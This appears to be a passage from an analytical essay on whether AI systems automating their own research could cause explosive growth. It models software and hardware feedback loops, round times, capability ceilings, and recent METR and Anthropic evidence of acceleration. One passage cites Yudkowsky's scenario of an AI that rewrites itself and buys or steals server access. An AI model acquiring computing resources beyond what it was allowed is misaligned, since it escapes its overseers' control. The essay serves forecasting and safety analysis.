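The history of chips contradicts the assumption in Solomonoff's second equation that each researcher can cut costs by the same percentage for ever. Bloom and colleagues, whose figures for the whole economy gave one of the estimates of λ, also studied the density of transistors on chips, which doubled about every two years for decades. Keeping up that pace took roughly 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Each doubling needed about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

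A fixed team would therefore have slowed down. But in the hardware loop, a chip that does twice as much work for the same money doubles the number of AI researchers a given budget can buy, and the next doubling needs only 14 percent more research effort. The method used for software gives the same answer. Density grew at a continuous rate of 0.35 a year and research effort at 0.067, so r for chips was about 5, well above most estimates for AI software.

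We can put this into Solomonoff's model by changing his second equation to

d(ln x)/dt = k c^λ x^(−β)

With R = 0.1, his blow-up comes after 11 years. It comes after 14.5 years if λ is 1 and β is 0.19, and after about 23 years if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.10, which gives the same r. Ever-growing research teams are good evidence that an early explosion is less likely, but they do not rule one out.

The value of 5 is probably too high for this purpose. It measures density rather than computing per dollar. Bloom and colleagues also estimated the number of researchers from research spending, and part of that money paid for equipment that copies cannot replace. If labour has a weight of only a third in chip research, an r of 5 falls to about 1.7. The record from 1971 to 2014 also doesn't show how close engineers now are to physical limits on transistor size.

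### Copies bought with income

Copies can also multiply without doing any research, if they earn enough to pay for more copies. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) models the effect on a whole economy. The modelled economy uses human labour, computers and other capital, such as factories and roads. When computers become cheap enough, people buy them to do human jobs.

This matters for growth because income can buy machines but cannot quickly buy people. Hanson assumed that the human population grew by 1.5 percent a year, however much the economy wanted more workers. In the steady state of his model,

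growth = (technology growth + labour share × population growth + computer share × fall in computer prices) / (1 − capital share − computer share)

The shares measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson set them at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. They add up to less than 1 because he assumed diminishing returns to all the inputs together. In his model, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year. When machines take over human jobs, labour's share of 0.25 moves to computers.

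| | People do the work | Machines do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 0.25 | 0 |
| Computer share | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Top of the fraction | 0.021 | 0.104 |
| Bottom of the fraction | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Time for the economy to double | 16 years | 18 months |

The numerator rises fivefold because falling computer prices now make labour cheaper too. The denominator halves because extra output pays for extra machines, which produce more output. This reinvestment adds more to each initial gain when income can buy nearly every input.

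If computer prices stopped falling, the same formula would give machines-only growth of 1 percent divided by 0.23, or about 4.3 percent a year, even with reinvestment. That is no faster than the old economy, so almost all of the jump to 45 percent depends on a price trend that Hanson took from outside the model. His economy is a case of the sum of copies. It grows much faster than before, but at a steady percentage, and the copies do not affect how quickly computers get cheaper. Sandberg (2009) also makes this point in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and adds that growth would speed up sooner if technology improved faster in a faster-growing economy.

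The result is also sensitive to the shares. When Hanson raised them by a fifth, and lowered technology growth to keep the old pace about the same, the doubling time fell below six months. If people remained essential for some jobs, so that labour kept a share of 0.05, the economy would double in 27 months instead of 18.

Growth kept accelerating only when he let production improve technology. In this variation, which economists call learning by doing, general technology advances with total output so far, and computer prices fall with accumulated experience of using computers. He set the strength of both effects so that the model still gave a 16-year doubling time when people did the work. When machines took over just enough work to lower labour's share from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time dropped to 13 months. At a share of 0.24, growth accelerated continually instead of settling at a steady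 rate.

Such a small change has this effect because the chosen values already put the economy close to the threshold. They imply that computer prices fall by 46 percent each time the world's experience with computers doubles, and they attribute the entire price trend to experience. Hanson regarded this variation as less conservative and based the rest of his paper on price trends taken from outside the model. The calculation is better evidence of what a blow-up requires than of whether one would happen.

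Growth also depends on how much of their income people would invest. Hanson (1998), *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, describes an economy with a slow mode and a fast one. In the slow mode, people's reluctance to postpone consumption determines the rate of return. In the fast mode, returns are so high that people invest nearly all they can, and the world's total wealth becomes the limit. A laboratory growing faster than the world economy could draw on outsiders' savings only for a time.

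### Designs, manufacturing and factories

Hanson assumed that owners could produce new machines and put them to use instantly. In practice, a laboratory can get more computing power by designing better chips, improving how factories make them, or paying for more factories, each of which has its own delay.

Copies could do much of the chip design work, since engineers already design and simulate chips on computers. A major new design usually takes two or three years. Once it is final, a factory needs at least about three months to turn blank silicon wafers into finished chips, and faster design work would not shorten that time.

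A new design also helps only the chips the laboratory has yet to buy. Suppose the laboratory owns 100,000 chips and buys 50,000 a year. If the next year's chips are twice as fast, its total computing rises to the equivalent of 200,000 old chips, a third more than the 150,000 it would have had without the new design. New software that was twice as efficient would, within days of its release, double the useful work of every chip the laboratory owns.

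Better manufacturing means fitting more transistors into the same area or making fewer faulty chips. New generations of manufacturing processes have typically arrived every two or three years, after much longer research into materials and machine tools. Copies could analyse test results and suggest changes, but they would have to try those changes on real wafers, which take months to pass through the factory. Manufacturing research therefore involves more waiting between steps than design research does, which limits how much copies working in parallel can speed it up.

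Building more chip factories takes money, workers and equipment, but no new discoveries. An advanced factory takes roughly two to four years to build and equip, and the suppliers of its machines may have to expand first. Even four years is short compared with the twenty or more it takes to raise and train a human researcher, and the finished factory can produce chips for a great many AI copies.

Buying or renting existing chips avoids the wait for new ones. In the fast scenario that Yudkowsky describes, an AI rewrites its own software or buys or steals access to servers "without the need to build new chip factories first". He compares this to a reactor running on prompt neutrons, which are released immediately. A loop that requires new factories is more like a reactor that depends on delayed neutrons. Existing chips can supply a burst of growth but can't sustain it, because there are only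 so many to acquire. A company that already uses a tenth of the world's AI computing could increase its share at most tenfold, even if it acquired all the rest.

At r = 0.8, most of the invented laboratory's software burst happens in the first year, before any factory begun on the day of automation could open. The hardware loop would therefore start to matter after the burst had begun to fade, and might then speed up software progress again.

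### How weak loops combine

Moravec's equations are an early example of two feedback loops that produce explosive growth only when combined. If each computer's power grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If the number of computers also grows in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge, and knowledge reaches infinity in a finite time.

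Sandberg reviews an economic model with the same property. In the model, new ideas come faster when there are more existing ideas and when researchers have more capital, and people reinvest a fixed share of output. With a fixed population, growth can blow up if the exponents on ideas and on capital add up to more than 1. Suppose they are 0.7 and 0.5, which add up to 1.2. With ideas alone, the percentage growth rate would fall, because 0.7 is below 1, and capital alone would run into diminishing returns. But each new idea raises output, some of the output becomes research capital, and the capital speeds up the search for the next idea.

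Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) generalised this reasoning to cover networks of research fields that help each other and loops in which higher output funds more research, and applied it to AI. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, build on their method. They measure each step of a loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of its steps' elasticities. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, growth accelerates without outside help.

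For the invented laboratory at r = 0.8, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.625. If software efficiency, A, rises by 1 percent, the extra copies speed up research by 0.5 percent. Further improvements also become harder to find, so with a fixed staff the yearly addition to A would rise by only 0.375 percent. Together, these effects raise the yearly addition by 0.875 percent, which is less than the 1 percent rise in A, so the growth rate falls.

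Suppose that software gains also bring in money, so that each 1 percent gain in efficiency lets the laboratory run 0.3 percent more chips. The laboratory would then have to increase its chips by 23 percent every time its software became twice as efficient. Each 0.3 percent increase in chips runs 0.3 percent more copies, which speed up research by another 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15 percent. The total rises to 1.025, and growth accelerates slightly. The blow-up would take about 3.6 years if the new chips arrived at once, and longer with real delivery times.

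Research on chips can close the gap in a similar way. We can compare how much each kind of research multiplies the copies when the total amount of research doubles:

| Source of extra copies | Returns | Copies after research doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Better software only | 0.8 | 1.74 times |
| Better chips only | 0.4 | 1.32 times |
| Both | 1.2 | 2.30 times |

Either kind of research alone would less than double the number of copies, so each round would be weaker than the last. But the better software runs on the better chips, so the two gains multiply, and the laboratory can run more than twice as many copies for the same yearly budget. The calculation assumes that each kind of research keeps a constant share of the labour and that the laboratory has time to replace its old chips.

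Adding the hardware loop makes the estimates of r for software less decisive. With chips held fixed, r was slightly more likely to be below 1 than above it. If the hardware loop is even moderately strong, a software r well below 1 could be enough for explosive growth. The estimate of 1.7 for chips would be enough without any contribution from software, provided that AI could do all the work of chip research, including the work in laboratories and factories.

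How much new chips relieve the shortage of experiments depends on how the laboratory uses them. If its training runs grow as fast as its chip supply, the number of near-frontier experiments does not rise.

In one of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's models, computing resources grow at a steady rate set outside the model, and knowledge grows faster and faster but never becomes infinite. Sandberg asks why growing knowledge should not also increase those resources, since a larger economy could pay for more computers. He points out that any positive feedback of this kind would make the model blow up.

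### Investors' money and AI's own work

Current growth in computing mostly resembles Kurzweil's outside supply. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that spending doubled, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of the growth, measured in doublings.

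AI contributes directly only to the smaller part, cheaper hardware. Even if AI had done a fifth of the research behind that hardware, it would explain only about 5 percent of the growth in computing. The contributions that companies have described look modest. In 2025, Google reported that its AlphaEvolve system, which uses language models to write and improve programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming AI chip. The system also produced a scheduling method that recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing worldwide. That is a lot of computing for one program to save, but the industry's total, growing 2.6-fold a year, rises by the same percentage in less than three days.

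It is harder to tell how much of the spending comes from AI revenue. When customers pay for work that copies have done and a company spends that money on chips, the chips are part of a feedback loop. Investors provide money because they expect copies to do work later. If a company spends $100 billion on chips and has $30 billion left from AI sales after its other costs, those sales funded at most 30 percent of the chips. The rest depends on investors' confidence, which may well come from what the copies have achieved but can also rise or collapse for other reasons.

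Outside money could still produce very fast progress. If the invented laboratory's chips increase 2.6-fold a year, its software at r = 0.8 becomes about 3,400 times as efficient in the first year, compared with a thousand times on fixed chips. In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency settles at 3.5 times its level before automation, instead of fading away. The growth is exponential, and it lasts only as long as somebody keeps paying for chips at that pace. (The calculation leaves out any shortage of experiments.)

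Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit the supply of computing. For example, if spending on AI computing started at half a percent of world output and doubled every year, it would equal today's entire output in less than eight years. Long before that, chips would have to earn back their cost, or buyers would have to slow their spending.

Electricity sets a similar limit. If chips do 40 percent more work per unit of electricity each year, computing that grows 2.6-fold a year would need nearly 1.9 times as much power each year as the year before, or 22 times as much after five years. Data centres that began with 1 percent of a country's electricity would then need an amount equal to 22 percent of its present supply. Chip research can ease this limit by making chips more efficient, but cheaper chips do not help a data centre that has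 run out of power.

Memory can become the limit in the same way, since a chip that calculates twice as fast may not run twice as many agents unless its memory improves too. Most memory is made in separate factories with their own construction times. If a laboratory is short of memory, software that reduces how much each agent uses would increase the number of copies years before a new factory could.

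## How long each round takes and where growth stops

New chip factories take years to build, and better software also takes time to reach the copies. The laboratory has to find an improvement, test it, build it into a new model and replace the old copies before the better copies can start on the next improvement. Generation time is the length of one such round. The equation for the software loop leaves out generation time, so in it every gain speeds up research as soon as it is discovered.

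A model of growth can ignore how long each round takes if the rounds are short. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away. The sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes it well enough. But a round of AI research can take months, in which case a smooth curve may be badly wrong.

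### Why a minimum round time prevents a blow-up

Suppose each round takes at least a day. The laboratory then completes at most 365 rounds a year, and each one raises software efficiency, A, by a finite amount, so A is still finite after any number of years. Growth can nevertheless be super-exponential. If A starts at 2 and every round squares it, A passes a trillion in the sixth round.

The paper's theorem gives two conditions for a blow-up, and both must hold. The round times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period, and the gains must add up to infinity. Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for missing the other, as two of the paper's examples show (with the first round set at one month):

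- The rounds take 1 month, 1/2 month, 1/3 month and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, about two months in, it has 620 digits. There is no blow-up, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... eventually exceeds any total.
- The nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. These times add up to about 100.6 months, while the gains add up to infinity, so A blows up. Yet after 100 months it is still only about 520.

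This difference can be hard to see from doubling times. If A doubles in the first month, quadruples in the second and rises eightfold in the third, its doubling time falls from a month to half a month to a third of a month. The doubling time is approaching zero, but A cannot blow up because every round still takes a month. So an r above 1 is enough for growth to accelerate, but a blow-up also requires the rounds to shrink toward zero length.

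### The invented laboratory with monthly updates

At r = 1.2, the invented laboratory's λ − β is 1/12, and on the day of automation its software efficiency grows at a rate of 0.9155 a month (10 × ln 3 a year, divided by 12). Suppose the laboratory installs each month's improvements together on the last day. Research then goes at the same speed all month, and

A next month = A × (1 + 0.9155 × A^(1/12))

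In the first month, A rises 92 percent, from 1 to 1.92. After allowing for greater difficulty, the extra copies make the next month's percentage gain 1.92^(1/12), or 1.056, times as large. A therefore grows 97 percent in the second month, to 3.77.

| Month | Gain during the month | A at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 97% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 102% | 7.6 |
| 6 | 123% | 76 |
| 9 | 152% | 1,070 |
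| 12 | 193% | 23,000 |

The continuous equation gave 8 trillion after twelve months. With monthly updates, the laboratory needs about two years to reach that level. At 13 months, when the continuous curve became infinite, A is about 71,000. The percentage gain keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential throughout.

The same calculation for other round lengths gives these first-year gains:

| Improvements take effect | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
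|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 12 | 12 |
| Every three months | 100 | 330 |
| Once a month | 370 | 23,000 |
| Once a week | 780 | 31 million |
| Continuously | 1,000 | 8 trillion |

Monthly rounds reduce the laboratory's gain by less than two-thirds at r = 0.8, but by a factor of more than 300 million at r = 1.2. They also make it matter less whether r is above or below the threshold, at least for the first year.

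The figure of 23,000 assumes that discoveries made in the same month do not build on each other. If they do, and only upgrading the copies has to wait, the gain after a year is about a million-fold, which is still millions of times smaller than the continuous result.

### How long rounds take in practice

The length of a round depends on the kind of improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, months for better pretraining methods, and seconds for changes to a model's scaffolding (the programs and instructions around it).

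According to Epoch AI, GPT-3's training took 15 days in 2020. GPT-4, released in 2023, took 95 days, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 89 in 2024 and xAI's Grok 3 took 90 in 2025. Across 38 leading language models released after 2020, Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year. The software loop instead requires this part of each round to get shorter.

Developers have had good reason to lengthen their training runs, since a longer run uses more computing without more chips. But a run that starts later can use better methods and hardware. Given this tradeoff, Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* finds that the best length, in years, is 1 divided by the continuous rate of progress. If software improves threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, the continuous rates are 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, so the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expected leading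 models to reach that length around 2027. For the invented laboratory, whose software improves at a continuous rate of 11 a year on fixed chips, the same rule gives 33 days, close to the monthly rounds in the example.

A whole round takes longer than its training run. In March 2025, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimated that training runs took about three months and that the gap between leading models was one to two years. Release dates are an imperfect guide to the length of a round. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement, and a laboratory can use the model for research during that time. Judging by version numbers such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, developers also seem to release updates between full generations now, and outsiders cannot tell how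 much new training each update involved.

There is less public information about reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. In early 2025, Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought described the training after pretraining as far shorter than pretraining, but growing in length and importance. Post-training a small model can take days. The four agents in the Athanor project finished their post-training work in 104 hours. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times for both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

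Changes to scaffolding take effect as soon as the agents restart. But an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding while the model stays the same would probably soon run out of useful changes. A laboratory therefore cannot avoid the slow rounds just by running more of the fast ones.

### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

Eth and Davidson answer that better software can shorten training itself. Suppose a run takes two months and the copies make training 30 times as efficient. The laboratory could use a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful system. They argue that run times could eventually approach zero if each run is somewhat shorter than the last. They also expect a laboratory in a hurry to choose shorter runs and to look for improvements that need no retraining, such as changing parts of an existing model.

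In the note on retraining, Davidson estimates how much retraining would slow acceleration. He assumes that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole round, the laboratory must also halve its training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. In a very fast scenario, where one doubling would have been enough, the laboratory needs two, so retraining causes a much larger proportional delay. The invented laboratory needs 12 doublings without retraining and 13 with it, which would move the continuous blow-up from about 13 months to 14.

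These small delays assume that training runs are already short when full automation arrives. Davidson also modelled a laboratory that had not shortened its training runs in advance. It uses half its computing for research and half for continually retraining its AI. The table gives the months until the model reaches infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
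|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If each training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. Davidson concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs have already become much shorter or improvements that need no retraining are large. The invented laboratory's sudden automation is closer to this case than to the gradual one.

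When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation for Forethought, using the gradual assumption, none of the headline probabilities changed by more than about two percentage points. But in all these models training times can shrink forever, so the theorem's first condition is met by assumption. A 90-day run would last about two hours after ten halvings and seven seconds after twenty. Long before that, as Trammell argues, the laboratory would reach steps it cannot divide among more chips, and it would still have to test each new model. A minimum round time therefore seems very likely, which makes a true blow-up very unlikely. Growth could still be fast, since even weekly rounds gave a 31-million-fold gain at r = 1.2.

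### How much better software can get

Growth also stops if the software has no room left to improve. No program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert, so a fixed amount of computing must have some limit. In Forethought's simulation, Davidson and Houlden put that limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI able to do all of AI research. (Each order of magnitude is a factor of ten in training efficiency.)

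The estimate starts with human learning. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations by the time they have grown up and learned a profession. If training the AI took 10^28, it would be 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Both figures are uncertain, so the estimated gap ranges from two to six orders of magnitude.

They then ask how far learning could improve on the human kind:

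| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| More training data for a system as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the advantages of the ablest people | 3 to 10 |
| A fundamentally better way of learning | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

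The low values multiply to about four orders of magnitude and the high values to about 14. The authors thought 14 was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to ten. Adding the two to six orders below human learning gives the total of six to 16.

The largest entry is also one of the most doubtful. It comes from applying a rule for training language models, about 20 tokens of text for each weight, to a brain with perhaps 10^14 connections. At one piece of data a second, a person takes in only about a billion pieces in 30 years, far fewer than 20 per connection. But the rule may not hold for brains. Without this entry, the high estimate falls from 14 orders of magnitude to nine. Past gains are little guide to where growth stops, because even the lowest ceiling, a million-fold gain, is far beyond the 700-fold fall in the computing needed to match GPT-2.

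Eth and Davidson give a more general reason to expect plenty of room for growth. Humans are probably the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible, so a ceiling at exactly the human level is unlikely. The software could still stall earlier for other reasons, which means two explosions could end at very different levels. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several of these reasons, including the limits of neural networks as a method and a lack of training data on skills that people never write down.

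If the range applies to the invented laboratory's A, the height of the ceiling has little effect on when A reaches it. With monthly rounds at r = 1.2 and nothing slowing the laboratory, A passes the lowest ceiling, a million, in the 16th month and the highest, 10^16, in the 27th, less than a year later.

How growth unfolds depends heavily on how early it starts to slow. In the logistic curve, the simplest model of levelling off, the percentage growth rate is multiplied by 1 − A/K, where A is the current level and K is the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth still runs at 90 percent of its full rate. Davidson and Houlden instead assume that returns fall by the same amount with every doubling. In their median case, growth stops accelerating after a gain of about 70-fold, far below the ceiling. They warn that returns might fall sooner than this if further progress needs enormous experiments,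 or stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

### From human speed to machine speed

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* combines the two limits into a sequence of four phases that its author considers plausible:

1. Human researchers set the pace, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
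4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

Suppose a laboratory like the invented one automates gradually. Its software efficiency doubles every round, and the first round takes 7.6 months, the human pace. If each round then takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 76 months, and software efficiency grows without limit as that point approaches.

Now suppose no round can take less than a month. The laboratory reaches this minimum after 20 rounds, or about five and a half years, when A has risen a million-fold. From then on A doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. On the date when A would have become infinite without the minimum, it is around 500 million. If the ceiling is 100 billion, the middle of Forethought's range, this third phase lasts less than a year and a half.

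Growth in the third phase is steady only if each round brings the same percentage gain. If each round adds a fixed amount instead, growth in that phase is linear. If the percentage gain keeps rising, as it did for the hypothetical laboratory with monthly updates, growth continues to accelerate after rounds stop getting shorter, until the ceiling begins to slow it.

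## Whether the data so far show acceleration

Suppose an index of AI capability used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30. The pace may have doubled just once, because the laboratory's staff started using a much better AI assistant. The AI may be improving its successors enough to keep the pace rising. Or the laboratory's owners may have started buying chips faster.

The explanations imply different growth from here. If AI help gave a one-off gain, the index continues to rise by about 30 points a year. If the feedback sustains itself, the yearly gain keeps growing even when the laboratory adds no staff or chips. If chips caused the rise, the yearly gain falls back towards 15 points once chip purchases slow down. The cleanest test would be to hold staff and chips fixed and see whether progress still speeds up. No company is likely to try that, so researchers must infer the answer from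 growth figures.

### Is the loop strong enough?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues proposed a test based on their method of multiplying the elasticities around a loop. For AI research, growth accelerates without outside help if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

The return to research, r, is measured against all research inputs together. One analysis sets r at 1 because software efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have research staff and experiment compute.

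For the other two factors, the paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Across many models, doubling the computing used in training goes with a gain of about 4.5 points, which makes the last factor 6.5 in the paper's units. This assumes that doubling software efficiency helps as much as doubling computing. With the first factor at 1, the product of the three factors exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

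To estimate the actual figure roughly, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When the older model came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. In a March 2026 poll, the median Anthropic researcher reported producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, whereas 15 percent per point would have made researchers about nine times as productive. At 9 percent per point, a 10 percent rise in research effort leads to a further rise of about 5.5 percent, then 3 percent, and the effect dies away.

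The estimate could easily be too high. People tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and the poll was about human labour, which is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of a third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, which is 3 percent per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19 percent, well above the threshold. The paper expects the effect to be growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

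The threshold itself depends on how fast software improves. The table assumes that research inputs triple every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Tenfold is Epoch AI's best guess for all training. If it is right, 9 percent per point would already be enough.

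The paper has almost no direct evidence on how much research effort rises with capability, which is the weakest part of its argument. The effect can be estimated indirectly from the trade-off between better models and more copies. Estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) imply that one extra point of capability is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more copies. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort by 1 percent times AI labour's share of the budget. If that share is a fifth, one point adds only 3 to 6 percent to research effort. For one point to add 15 percent, running AI researchers would have to take up at least half the budget, and no laboratory publishes that share.

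In a research note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the paper's calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck, and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### The public measures

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The index therefore shows one clear increase in pace, in the spring of 2024, followed by more than two years of fairly steady progress.

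Growth in computing and software at their usual rates can explain that steady progress. If doubling either one adds 4.5 points, a gain of 16 points a year requires their product to grow about twelvefold a year. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, so software would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year, which is close to estimates from before AI did much research.

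METR's time horizons seem to show more acceleration. Anthropic reports that the length of task a model can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. In its examples, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. But growth across these examples slowed, from about 22-fold in the first year to eightfold in the second.

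That does not mean progress slowed, because multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models would have seemed to improve unusually fast while their horizons were rising through the easier range.

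The measure also has an upper limit. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, near the longest its tasks could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results for METR on public models that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

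The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI systems improve themselves only at tasks a program can check, they could speed up coding while people still have to choose the research directions.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that such measures greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's data on the length of real internal tasks that its models complete 80 percent of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the original AI 2027 scenario would predict. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, so the gap is plausible. But staff may also give better models harder work, which would hide some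 of the improvement. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail of this kind.

### What the companies measure

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also found that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress for a sustained period. The two findings are compatible, because even if the 26 percent took no time and everything else went at the old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

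Other internal figures look more dramatic. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another Claude model, reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* reports that OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August. If each agent workday equalled a human one, total labour would be 4.1 times human labour alone. With λ at 0.5, that would make research about twice as fast. But running time does not measure useful work, and OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period.

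The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The benchmark index that Anthropic uses gave 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

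METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, and attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If AI caused 80 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7. That is less than a doubling, but the interval easily includes one. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

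A near-doubling of the overall pace could require a much larger speed-up in software. If Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year and its training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, software provided about a third of the earlier gain. Software would then have to improve about 3.6 times as fast as before to raise the overall pace to 1.9 times its earlier level. The staff's estimate of a fourfold gain in output may therefore conflict less with METR's result than it appears to.

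The result compares only two periods, so it could reflect either a one-off rise or a continuing one. For example, if progress is normally 15 points a year, one extra jump of 15 points doubles that year's gain without changing the next year's. Anthropic's earlier estimates were at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR explained that its own figure was higher than the last because it included unreleased models, so the apparent rise across these estimates may not reflect a trend. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), acknowledges that public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

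Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the study and was not confident.

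Even so, the finding surprised some forecasters. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In August 2025, METR had asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely growth in effective computing was to triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent.

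### Why curves mislead

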